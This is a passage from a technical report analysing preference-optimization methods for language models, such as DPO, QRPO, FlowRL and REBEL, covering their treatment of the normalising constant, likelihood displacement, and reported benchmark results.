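[ log( π(y|x)/π*(y|x) ) + e ]²

If the training outputs come from the current model and the gradient treats them as fixed, the error e contributes 2e times the average of ∇ log π to the gradient. That average is always zero because the model's probabilities sum to one, so the error adds noise to each update but does not change its average direction. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a term a baseline.

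Training on a fixed dataset is more vulnerable to errors in the estimated normalising constant than training on the current model's own outputs. If the estimate is too high, training lowers the probability of every output in the dataset and raises that of outputs outside it. If the estimate is too low, training does the reverse. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the exact constant, π* is the unique minimum of the loss for any source that covers all possible outputs. For a wrong constant, they prove only that the gradient is zero at π* when the outputs come from the current model.

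These two cases explain much of what happened when researchers tried different substitutes for Z.

### A fixed constant

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), from 2024, used the simplest one. Its reward is the estimated probability P that an output beats a fresh draw from the current model, which also serves as the reference for the next round of training. SPPO replaces log Z with 1/(2β), which gives the loss

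[ log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − (P − 1/2)/β ]²

Training thus raises the probability of any output that wins more than half of its comparisons. The choice makes some sense because a model's outputs win, on average, exactly half of their comparisons with one another. But using 0.5 for β log Z again takes the average of logarithms, which is too low unless every output is equally good. If people's choices followed a reward without any noise, P would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β log Z at β = 0.1 would be 0.77. An output that beats 60% of its rivals should then become less probable, but SPPO makes it more probable. Sampling fresh outputs in each round limits the effect of this error.

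### A learned constant

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train a small network to predict log Z from the prompt. Their loss comes from generative flow networks, a family of methods for sampling objects in proportion to a reward:

w × [ log Z_φ(x) + (1/|y|) log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − r̂(x,y)/β ]²

Z_φ is the prediction of a three-layer network trained on the same loss as the language model. Zhu and colleagues divide by |y|, the number of tokens in the output, because gradients otherwise explode on reasoning thousands of tokens long. The model generates eight outputs for each prompt, and r̂ is an output's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The weight w corrects for outputs that a slightly older version of the model generated. In this report's convention, the temperature is 1/15.

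The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods.

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7% | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% |

FlowRL also did best on three programming benchmarks, but it sometimes lost by a wide margin on individual mathematics benchmarks. On AMC 2023, the 7B model scored 54.5% when trained with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. Removing the weight w cut the 7B average to 26.7%.

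The network seems to have contributed nothing. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced its predictions with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to match the network's usual output. Average accuracy was 36.2%, against 35.6% with the trained network. They attribute this to the short training run, which gives a randomly initialised network only a few hundred steps to learn a complicated quantity.

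A different explanation, suggested by the loss, is that there was hardly anything to learn. For a given group of outputs, the prediction that minimises the loss is roughly the group's average of r̂/β − (1/|y|) log(π/π_ref). The normalised rewards average zero by construction, and the log ratio per token stays small while the model is close to the reference, so the best prediction is near zero for every prompt. The true constant is far from zero. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the normalised rewards are +1 and −1, and log Z at a temperature of 1/15 is about 14.3. (Dividing by length changes this figure slightly.) The network had learned a baseline, which also works with modest random errors when the outputs come from the current model.

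### Removing the network

Liu and colleagues went on to drop the network. Their method, GFlowRL, computes a substitute for log Z from the group of G outputs already generated for training:

c(x) = (1/G) Σ_i [ r(x,y_i)/β − log( π_old(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x) ) ]

Here π_old is the version of the model that wrote the outputs. They call c(x) a Monte Carlo estimate of log Z, but it is an average of logarithms. By the identity in the first section of this report, its expected value is

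log Z(x) − KL(π_old‖π*)

and this equals log Z(x) only once the model has already reached π*. At the start of training, when π_old is the reference model, it is the average reward divided by β. They prove that π* is a fixed point of the method if the loss does not divide by length, which is consistent with this. Before the fixed point, c(x) works as a baseline, and they themselves compare it to the group average that GRPO subtracts.

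GFlowRL makes two further changes that stabilise training. Its loss limits the influence of outputs with very large errors, allowing more room for raising probabilities than for lowering them, and it caps the weight given to outdated outputs. In FlowRL's published training log, the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps, while with GFlowRL it never exceeded 6.2.

The 7B model averaged 40.9% on the mathematics benchmarks, up from 35.6% with FlowRL. Without the limit on large errors it averaged 37.0%, so most of the improvement came from the limit rather than the new constant. The method also worked on mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. FlowRL failed to converge on these models. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 78.3%, against 75.8% for GRPO. On a 235-billion-parameter model, it averaged 83.4% after 30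 training steps, against 82.4% for GRPO after 100.

These are good results for a training method, but weak evidence that the models' outputs follow a reward-weighted distribution. In an ablation with shorter training, changing the temperature from 1 to 1/15 moved accuracy only between 36.4% and 38.2%, whereas π* itself would change enormously. Dividing by length also changes the target. If the loss reached zero, the model would be

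π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( |y| × ( r(x,y)/β − c(x) ) )

With outputs of 1,000 tokens and the method's default temperature of 1/8, one extra point of reward would multiply an output's odds by e^8000. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the target depends on length and consider the distortion mild when the lengths in a group are similar. Similar lengths do give the answers in a group similar temperatures, but at 1,000 tokens those temperatures are still about 1,000 times lower than the nominal one.

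Zhu and colleagues prove that, without the division by length, their loss has the same expected gradient as KL(π‖π*), which the KL-penalised objective already minimises. So although both papers present matching a distribution as an alternative to maximising reward, the advantage over PPO and GRPO probably comes more from the temperature, the length division and the limits on large updates than from a different goal.

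### Estimating the constant before training

Z(x) does not depend on the model in training, so Wang and colleagues estimate it once, in advance. Outputs from the reference model would be a poor basis on hard problems, where it rarely finds a correct answer, so they generate outputs from a stronger model, the proposal q, and correct for the difference:

Z(x) = E_{y~q} [ ( π_ref(y|x)/q(y|x) ) × exp(r(x,y)/β) ]

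This is importance sampling. If the proposal q were π*, every weighted sample would equal Z(x) exactly, so one would be enough. A proposal that produces high-reward outputs more often than the reference does can greatly reduce the variance. But a strong model may also produce text that is very unlikely under the reference, and over thousands of tokens the ratio π_ref/q can become extremely small.

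Their method, DISA, works in three steps:

1. Generate eight outputs per prompt from a model with 235 billion parameters, and take the logarithm of the average weight.
2. Train a small network to predict this value from the prompt, then freeze it.
3. Train the language model with FlowRL's loss, using the frozen predictions as log Z.

The choice of eight samples came from a test on about 500 prompts that compared smaller samples with a pool of 32 outputs. Going from two samples to eight cut the variance by about 75% and the typical relative error by about half, as happens with almost any average when the sample size quadruples. The test also can't detect high-reward outputs that are missing from the pool.

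| Starting model | GRPO | GSPO | FlowRL | DISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.8% | 29.3% | 33.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.4% | 62.7% | 64.8% | 65.5% |

The table shows average accuracy on the same six mathematics benchmarks (GSPO is a variant of GRPO). The fair comparison is between DISA and FlowRL, which differ only in the source of log Z, and DISA leads by less than one percentage point. It is hard to conclude much from this lead, because elsewhere in the paper the same method on the same Qwen3 model averages 61.3%, which differs from the table's figure by six times as much. The evidence that DISA produces more varied solutions than FlowRL is a little stronger. A language model that rated the variety of solution strategies from 1 to 5 gave DISA 3.72, FlowRL 3.40, GRPO 3.02 and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B 3.90.

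Changing the proposal made a far bigger difference. With a 4-billion-parameter proposal, the Qwen3 average fell from 65.5% to 37.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to noisier estimates. But noisier labels would have raised the small network's error on unseen prompts, since no network can predict noise in unseen labels, and that error was about 0.005 with both proposals. Unless they rescaled the labels, the weaker proposal's estimates must have had little noise but been wrong. This could happen if its eight outputs for a hard problem usually included no correct answer.

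The result also seems to conflict with *GFlowRL*, where random numbers did no harm. The size of the errors probably explains the difference. Random errors of about 1 are small beside reward terms of around 15, but errors of 50 would obscure the reward even if they cancelled on average. When the loss is divided by length, a constant error does not quite cancel either, and it favours longer outputs if the estimate is too high and shorter ones if it is too low.

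Temperature affected the results as the variance formula predicts. With Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, lowering the temperature from 1/15 to 1/20 cut the share solved at the first attempt from 31.8% to 13.8%, while raising it to 1/10 reduced that share by less than a percentage point.

Two other methods from 2025 also estimate the constant from samples. VAR minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(π*‖π), which amounts to ordinary fine-tuning with each reference output weighted by exp(r/β)/Z(x). An error in Z(x) does less harm there because it multiplies the weights of all outputs for a prompt by the same factor. The prompt then has too much or too little influence on training, but the relative weights of its outputs stay the same.

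Reward Partition Optimization is a response to DRO, an earlier method that uses the same squared loss and, as Matrenok and colleagues describe it, learns the constant jointly with the model. Reward Partition Optimization instead estimates the constant from the rewards recorded in a dataset, which removes the extra network. This estimate can be biased because the constant, Z(x), is an average over the reference model's outputs. If better models wrote the recorded outputs, a plain average over them is too high, and with a fixed dataset this error moves the optimum.

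### Pass-or-fail rewards

Z(x) is much easier to estimate when the reward is a pass-or-fail check. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their target is the reference model restricted to correct proofs, which is the low-temperature limit of π*. Z(x) is then the reference model's pass rate on the problem.

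They estimate the pass rate during training from the outputs that the model is generating anyway, adjusted for how far the model has moved from the reference, and never let the estimate fall below 0.0001. Each output gets the score

min( ( p(y|x)/π(y|x) )^(1−α) − 1, 10 )

where p is the target, whose formula contains 1/Z(x), and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Low values of α preserve a variety of proofs, and values near 1 favour getting a single attempt right. At α = 0.25 the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method they tested, and at 0.995 or above it matched reinforcement learning on the first attempt.

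In an ablation, using 128 samples per problem to estimate Z(x) was not clearly better than using 4. A pass rate has no long tail, so it can need far fewer samples than the normal rewards in the table. The relative variance of one sample is (1 − p)/p, where p is now the pass rate, and does not depend on temperature. For a problem that the reference model solves half the time, the typical error is 50% with 4 samples and 9% with 128.

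An error of 50% is still large, but the method tolerates it because of how the score uses Z(x). Wrong proofs always score −1. A correct proof scores higher by (p/π)^(1−α), up to the cap, so an error in Z(x) multiplies the advantage of every correct proof of that problem by the same factor. At α = 0.999, even a tenfold error changes the advantage by only 0.2%. At α = 0.25, the same error changes the advantage 5.6-fold, which affects the problem's weight in training but not which proofs training favours.

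On hard problems with a pass rate of 1%, even 128 samples leave a typical error of 88% in the estimate. Most groups of four outputs contain no correct proof, so all four score the same and the model learns nothing from them, whatever the estimate. The ablation is therefore weak evidence about rewards with many possible values, and it does not contradict the figure of 10^40 from Matrenok and colleagues.

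### Changing the reward so that the constant is known

Matrenok and colleagues turn the problem around. If Z(x) depends only on the distribution of rewards, a developer can choose a reward whose distribution is known. Their method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's outputs that score no higher:

r_q(x,y) = P( r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y) ), with y′ drawn from π_ref

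An output that beats 90% of the reference model's outputs gets 0.9. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of the reference model's own outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards looked like. The constant is then an elementary integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( exp(1/β) − 1 )

It is the same for every prompt. At β = 0.1 it is about 2,203, so β log Z is 0.77. The loss becomes

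[ r_q(x,y) − β log( β( exp(1/β) − 1 ) ) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ]²

and at first it raises only the probability of outputs above the 77th percentile. At β = 0.01 the threshold is the 95th percentile, and at β = 0.001 it is the 99th.

The uncertainty now lies in the quantile, whose standard error with n reference outputs is at most 1/(2√n), or 0.16 for n = 10, whatever the temperature β. This is a large improvement on estimating Z(x) directly, but somewhat smaller than the standard error suggests, because the loss compares the quantile with β times a log ratio. An error of 0.16 in the quantile therefore shifts the target for the log ratio by 1.6 at β = 0.1, and by more than 50 at β = 0.003.

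Using quantiles instead of raw rewards changes the target distribution, because quantiles preserve the order of the rewards but not the sizes of the gaps between them. The new target also can't make any output more than about 1/β times as probable as it was under the reference model. Matrenok and colleagues interpret this target as an approximation of best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1. Developers who want a differently shaped target can apply a further function to the quantile and compute the new constant with the same kind of integral. For example, mapping the quantiles to a standard normal distribution gives Z = exp(1/(2β²)) exactly, without sampling. In preliminary experiments, the logarithm of the quantile did slightly worse than the plain quantile.

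The QRPO paper compares QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs. DPO uses only the order of the two outputs, REBEL fits the difference between their rewards with a squared loss, and SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log probability per token. Each method had the same budget of 225 trained models, and all rewards came from one reward model, ArmoRM. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

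| Starting model | Training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B | UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO leads on Llama and roughly ties with the best alternative on Mistral. Matrenok and colleagues also report that longer answers had higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, with little such trend under QRPO and REBEL, which use the reward's numerical value. The Llama model trained on UltraFeedback is less consistent with this finding. Its win rate was 65.6% without the length adjustment, nearly 16 points higher than with it, which suggests that its answers were long.

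On LeetCode programming problems, the reward is the share of test cases that a program passes. The table shows the average share on the test problems, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | Test cases passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model (Llama 8B) | 20.9 ± 0.5% |
| Fine-tuning on correct programs | 18.8 ± 1.1% |
| SimPO | 22.3 ± 1.4% |
| REBEL | 26.1 ± 1.8% |
| DPO | 30.2 ± 1.4% |
| QRPO | 32.7 ± 1.0% |

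The paper attributes QRPO's lead to the information lost when rewards are converted to preferences. But REBEL keeps the size of the reward differences and still did worse than DPO, which discards it, so something else about the loss functions must matter at least as much.

The chat results raise a similar doubt. For Magpie-Air, QRPO estimated the quantile from a single reference output per prompt. The estimate is 1 if the training output scores at least as high as the reference output and 0 otherwise, so it carries the same information as a preference label. Least squares can average these labels across similar examples into something like a quantile, but training never uses a finely graded reward. Adding more reference outputs steadily improved results when the training outputs came from the reference model, but hardly helped when the training outputs came from a stronger model, as in Magpie-Air.

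The exact value of Z may not have mattered much either. The best chat results came at β = 0.0003, where β log Z is 0.998, so using 1 instead would be nearly the same. With one reference output, the target at that temperature is a log ratio of about +8 for an output that wins its comparison and about −3,300 for one that loses. Matrenok and colleagues observed that small temperatures lowered the probability of nearly all the training outputs, including the chosen ones, and that the models improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply. At β = 0.1, the chosen outputs became more probable and the rejected ones less, as the formula predicts. The researchers recommend larger temperatures for models that have to do many tasks.

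The formula can fail when many programs have the same reward. Suppose that 80% of the reference model's programs for a problem pass no tests. Each of them then has a quantile of 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.77 at β = 0.1, so training would make these failing programs more probable. The paper gives a separate formula for rewards with only a few possible values, based on how often each value occurs. In this example, it would raise the threshold to between about 0.84 and 0.88, depending on how the other 20% of programs score. For LeetCode, however, the researchers treated the pass rate as continuous.

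Quantiles also become less informative as the model improves, because eventually almost all of its outputs beat almost all of the reference model's. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in rounds, using the latest model as the new reference each time. For a fixed reward, they show that two rounds at temperature β have the same optimum as one round at β/2. This is not true for quantiles, because each new reference model changes the reward. Two rounds at β = 0.1 make the best outputs up to 100 times as probable as they were at the start, compared with up to 20 times for one round at β = 0.05.

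## What is gained and lost by learning only from reward differences?

QRPO keeps the normalising constant and picks a reward for which its value is known. DPO removes the constant by subtraction. Solved for the reward, the formula for π* gives β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for any two outputs a and b to one prompt, so it disappears from the difference of their rewards:

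r(x,a) − r(x,b) = β log( π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ) − β log( π*(b|x)/π_ref(b|x) )

The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but this difference. Substituting it into σ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ) gives the probability that a person prefers a to b, written in terms of two language models. DPO puts the model in training, π, in place of π* and makes the observed choices as likely as possible. For each pair, it minimises

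−log σ( h(x,chosen) − h(x,rejected) ), where h(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

The practical gain is large because training needs no reward model and generates no text. It uses only the probabilities of the two outputs under the two models. Developers can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance, which halves peak memory use, according to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

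The derivation is limited because its formula for π* holds only at the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL penalty only at that point, not during training. In reinforcement learning, an explicit KL term penalizes drift from the reference policy at every step.

### Regressing on the gap

A developer who has numerical rewards can use the size of the gap as well as its sign. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, fit the difference with a squared loss:

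[ ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ) − β( log( π(a|x)/π_t(a|x) ) − log( π(b|x)/π_t(b|x) ) ) ]²

Here π_t is the model at the start of round t. It serves as the reference for that round and usually generates both outputs. If the fit is perfect for every pair, log(π/π_t) equals r/β plus a term c(x) that is the same for every output. Probabilities sum to one, so c(x) must be −log Z(x), and the new model is exactly the reward-weighted version of π_t. With a fixed reward, T such rounds act like one round at temperature β/T, so the pull towards the original model weakens with every round unless the reward includes a penalty for drift.

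Nobody can expect a perfect fit for every possible pair of texts. Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee that needs only a small average squared error, ε, on the kind of pairs the method samples. The best of the T models then falls short of any comparison model's average reward by at most the order of

√(1/T) + √(Cε)

C is the largest ratio, over all outputs, of the comparison model's probability to the probability under the source of the second output. In the four-output example, C is 20 if the comparison model always answers D and the second output comes from the reference model. C can be extremely large for long texts, so the bound is more useful as a warning about coverage than as an estimate.

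In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) apply the same squared loss to a fixed dataset, using rewards they compute once before training. They prove that, if the data are diverse enough, this loss has the same optimum as the KL-penalised objective.

### What a difference leaves undetermined

Adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward doesn't change either of these losses or π*, so with unlimited data, learning only from reward differences loses nothing. It can even help, because subtraction removes the arbitrary offset that a reward model trained on comparisons has for each prompt. The offset is arbitrary because the reward model's own training loss contains only differences.

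Problems arise when the pairs cover only some of the outputs. In the four-output example at β = 1, the pairs (A, B) and (C, D) each have a reward gap of 1.

| Output | Reward | Reference probability | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.146 | −1.23 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.238 | −0.23 |
| C | 2 | 0.15 | 0.323 | 0.77 |
| D | 3 | 0.05 | 0.293 | 1.77 |

A loss built on reward differences treats two bad outputs, A and B, the same as two good ones, C and D, if the gap within each pair is the same, even though A and B should lose probability and C and D should gain it. With a pass-or-fail checker, for example, two wrong answers have a gap of zero, and so do two correct answers.

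If comparisons link all four outputs, they recover the missing information, because only one set of probabilities has the right ratios and sums to one. In real text, almost all of the probability belongs to outputs that appear in no pair. The data then determine the relative probabilities of the two outputs in a pair, but not whether the pair should gain or lose probability against all other outputs. This is an argument for methods like QRPO, which fit each output's own reward.

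### Falling likelihood

Suppose the log-probabilities of a chosen and a rejected output start at −20 and −21, and training moves them to −25 and −31. The margin grows from 1 to 6, so with a coefficient of 0.1, the DPO loss for this pair drops from 0.69 to 0.47. But the chosen output is now about 150 (e^5) times less likely than before, and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely. The loss would have dropped by the same amount if the chosen output's log-probability had risen to −17.5 and the rejected one's had fallen to −23.5.

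*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The paper describes it as benign if the probability goes to outputs about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Displacement also occurs outside the training examples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports large falls in the likelihood of both chosen and rejected outputs on held-out test data.

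Some of the fall in the chosen outputs' log-probability would occur even with perfect training. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument for this by Rafailov and colleagues. The average of log(π/π_ref) over outputs from the reference model equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive. If the reference model has already trained on the chosen outputs, they resemble its own, so any change to the model lowers their average log-probability.

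The argument doesn't show that the fall is inevitable, because chosen outputs are better than typical ones, but the fall can still happen. Suppose a Bradley–Terry annotator chooses between two random reference outputs in the four-output example. Output A makes up 35% of the chosen outputs because it is so common. Moving the model exactly to π* at β = 1 then lowers the average log-probability of the chosen outputs by 0.18.

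In that case the lost probability goes to C and D, which should receive it. Real training doesn't guarantee this. Fisch and colleagues analyse a dataset in which no output appears in more than one pair, with a model that can set each output's probability separately. DPO's loss approaches its minimum whenever the probability of the rejected outputs goes to zero and the probability of the chosen ones stays above zero, however slightly. Nearly all of the probability can then end up on outputs that aren't in the data. Increasing β slows this process, but the same outcome remains possible.

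*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It shows that the DPO loss also follows from a defective objective, one that penalises drift only on the outputs in the dataset. Let t = π/π_ref for an output. The KL penalty averages t log t over the reference model's outputs, and t log t is smallest at t = 1/e. If the penalty covers only the dataset's outputs, and some other output has at least as high a reward, the optimum therefore gives every output in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability. This proves that a sound objective and a defective one can lead to the same loss, but not that training finds the defective solution.

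A method called SquaredPO replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. Of the chosen outputs that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

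With a win rate of 51%, SquaredPO avoided damage but hardly improved the model. Its formula suggests why. The implicit reward is β log(t)/t, where t is an output's probability relative to the reference model. This reward peaks at t = 2.72, so the loss does not favor raising a chosen output's probability beyond that point. A hundredfold drop in a rejected output's probability changes the reward by 460β, against 4.6β under DPO. SquaredPO therefore needs a much smaller change to separate a pair, after which its training signal fades. Pipano and colleagues used β = 0.01, a standard choice for DPO, without tuning it for SquaredPO. Running DPO with a much larger β would show how much of the stability comes from the new penalty.

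### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute much of the lost probability to what they call the squeezing effect. A language model uses a softmax to turn a score for each token into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of a rejected token also raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last is rejected, a step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The middle token loses about half its probability, although nothing in the data marked it as worse, and the most likely token gains.

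The effect is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely, which is common when other models or people wrote the outputs. Ren and Sutherland tracked outputs similar to the chosen and rejected ones, and none became more probable during DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the model's confidence in most outputs falls much faster during DPO than during ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the redistribution in a simple classifier. It proposes weakening the push against a rejected output only after that output has become very unlikely, since many rejected outputs are still informative before then.

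Squeezing can't be the whole explanation. If both outputs are single tokens and each token has its own adjustable score, the upward push on the chosen token exactly cancels the side effect, and the chosen token always gains probability. Longer outputs soon diverge, so no upward push in the same context offsets the push against a late token in the rejected output.

Razin and colleagues found that the chosen output's probability can fall even when each output is a single token, because a real model's token scores are not independent. Each score is the inner product of the token's vector with an internal vector that summarises the prompt. DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Every other token's score rises or falls depending on how well its vector aligns with that direction.

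A toy case with two dimensions, agreement and emphasis, shows how this can go wrong. Let Yes be (2, 0), No be (−2, 0) and Never be (−3, 1). Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the internal vector by (1, −1), which changes the score of Yes by +2, No by −2 and Never by −4. No becomes more likely relative to Never, as intended, but if the tokens started at 10%, 85% and 5%, Yes is now at 86% and No at 13%. The subtraction removed most of the disagreement that No and Never share.

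Razin and colleagues saw this in real models trained on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and versions of Yes were among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Sure to Yes, the probability of Sure fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while Maybe, No and Never became more likely.

Their larger experiment used unsafe requests. For each one, the model wrote two answers, and a refusal ranked above an answer that complied. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and another reward model picked the winner. After DPO, the share of training requests refused fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals of test requests fell by similar amounts. This shows how harmful the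 ambiguity between good pairs and bad pairs can be. When both answers were refusals, both deserved a high reward, but the loss contained only the small difference between them.

To find which pairs cause the damage, the researchers give each pair a score. They sum the model's internal vectors over each output, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen output's sum. On the UltraFeedback dataset, pairs with higher scores produced larger falls in the probability of the chosen outputs, and pairs with low scores produced rises. Edit distance between the texts did not predict the falls. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals.

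Displacement is often harmless in general chat, where many answers are about equally good, but it is more likely to do harm in mathematics, where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to worsen performance on mathematics and reasoning.

### Three ways to use the size of a gap

When a reward model assigns hard labels to the pairs, DPO keeps only the order of the rewards, so a gap of 0.1 counts the same as a gap of 3. Human labels lose less information about the size of the gap on average, because people disagree more about closer pairs, but most datasets have only one label per pair.

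Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put the gap inside the loss. Let m be the chosen output's implicit reward minus the rejected output's. Their method, ODPO, minimises

−log σ( m − Δ )

where the offset Δ grows with the reward gap. They derive it by adding independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to both implicit rewards. The difference between the noisy rewards exceeds zero with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(m), and it exceeds Δ with probability σ(m − Δ).

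In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set the offset Δ to the logarithm of the reward gap g, which makes Δ negative for gaps below 1. The loss then becomes log(1 + g exp(−m)), so pairs with tiny gaps add little to it. The gap therefore works more like a weight on the pair, although the paper presents the offset as a minimum lead for the chosen output.

InfoNCA, from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, uses soft labels instead. (This is not the team behind MC-PO.) Imagine K outputs to one prompt, of which one comes from π* and the others from π_ref, in random order. The probability of getting these outputs with the one from π* in position i is proportional to

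π*(y_i|x) × (the product of π_ref(y_j|x) over all j ≠ i)

Dividing by the product of all K reference probabilities leaves π*(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x), which equals exp(r_i/β)/Z(x). Z(x) is the same for every position, so it cancels when the K values are rescaled to sum to one. The probability that output i is the one from π* is therefore

s_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

This extends the identity for two sources to K outputs. InfoNCA uses the s_i as labels and trains the model to predict them:

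−Σ_i s_i log( exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j) ), where h_i = b log( π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x) )

As with pairs from two sources, the optimum is π* only if the coefficient b is 1. As the label temperature β (α in the paper) goes to zero, the label of the highest-reward output goes to 1 and the other labels go to 0. With K = 2, the loss then becomes −log σ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) ), which is the DPO loss.

The table compares the methods on single pairs with β = 1. The push is how quickly the loss falls as m starts to rise from zero.

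| Method | Push at gap 0.1 | Push at gap 1 | Push at gap 3 | Best m for gap g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No limit |
| Offset of log g (ODPO) | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.75 | No limit |
| Soft label (InfoNCA) | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.45 | g |
| Squared error (REBEL) | 0.20 | 2.00 | 6.00 | g |

An offset changes how strongly the loss pushes the margin up, but the push never reaches zero. With soft labels and regression, the push stops when the margin matches the true reward gap. Soft labels limit the effect of reward errors because their push never exceeds 0.5, while a single very wrong score can dominate a squared loss. Neither method prevents likelihood from falling, since the margin can be correct at any overall level of likelihood. Razin and colleagues' theory covers REBEL as well as DPO.

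### Does the size of the gap help?

The clearest evidence in favour comes from Gao and colleagues' summarisation experiments. They compared REBEL with a version of DPO that ran in the same rounds, on fresh outputs from the current model, but used only the order of the rewards. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 55.1% of the time, against 47.2% for the DPO version. With 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 70.2% and 63.1%. The standard deviations over three runs were about 1.4 points.

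The advantage nearly vanished in their experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where both methods trained on the best and worst of five answers. On AlpacaEval 2, REBEL scored 48.3% to DPO's 44.9% with the length adjustment, but 41.8% to 41.6% without it. On Arena-Hard, it scored 34.5% to DPO's 34.0%, and two more rounds of REBEL lowered its score to 30.0%. The advantage may have been larger with summaries because two random summaries often have similar rewards, so a hard label exaggerates many small gaps. The rewards of the best and worst of five answers are usually far apart, so the label discards less information. REBEL also had no clear advantage over DPO in the QRPO experiments.

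ODPO's results are also strongest in small, controlled tests. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using many values of β, and looked for runs that no other run beat on both sentiment and KL divergence. All of these runs used ODPO with 5,000 pairs, and 66% did with 7,500. In a toxicity test with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half while DPO barely changed it. DPO came closer to ODPO with 10,000 pairs. On summaries, ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons with DPO at five sampling temperatures. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so only the 62% is clearly above chance.

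Chen and colleagues tested soft labels with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt, each scored by GPT-4. The last column is from human judges.

| Method | Data per prompt | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Best answer and one other | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| DPO | Best answer paired with each other | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
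| DPO | All six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | Four answers with scores | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | Four answers with scores | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

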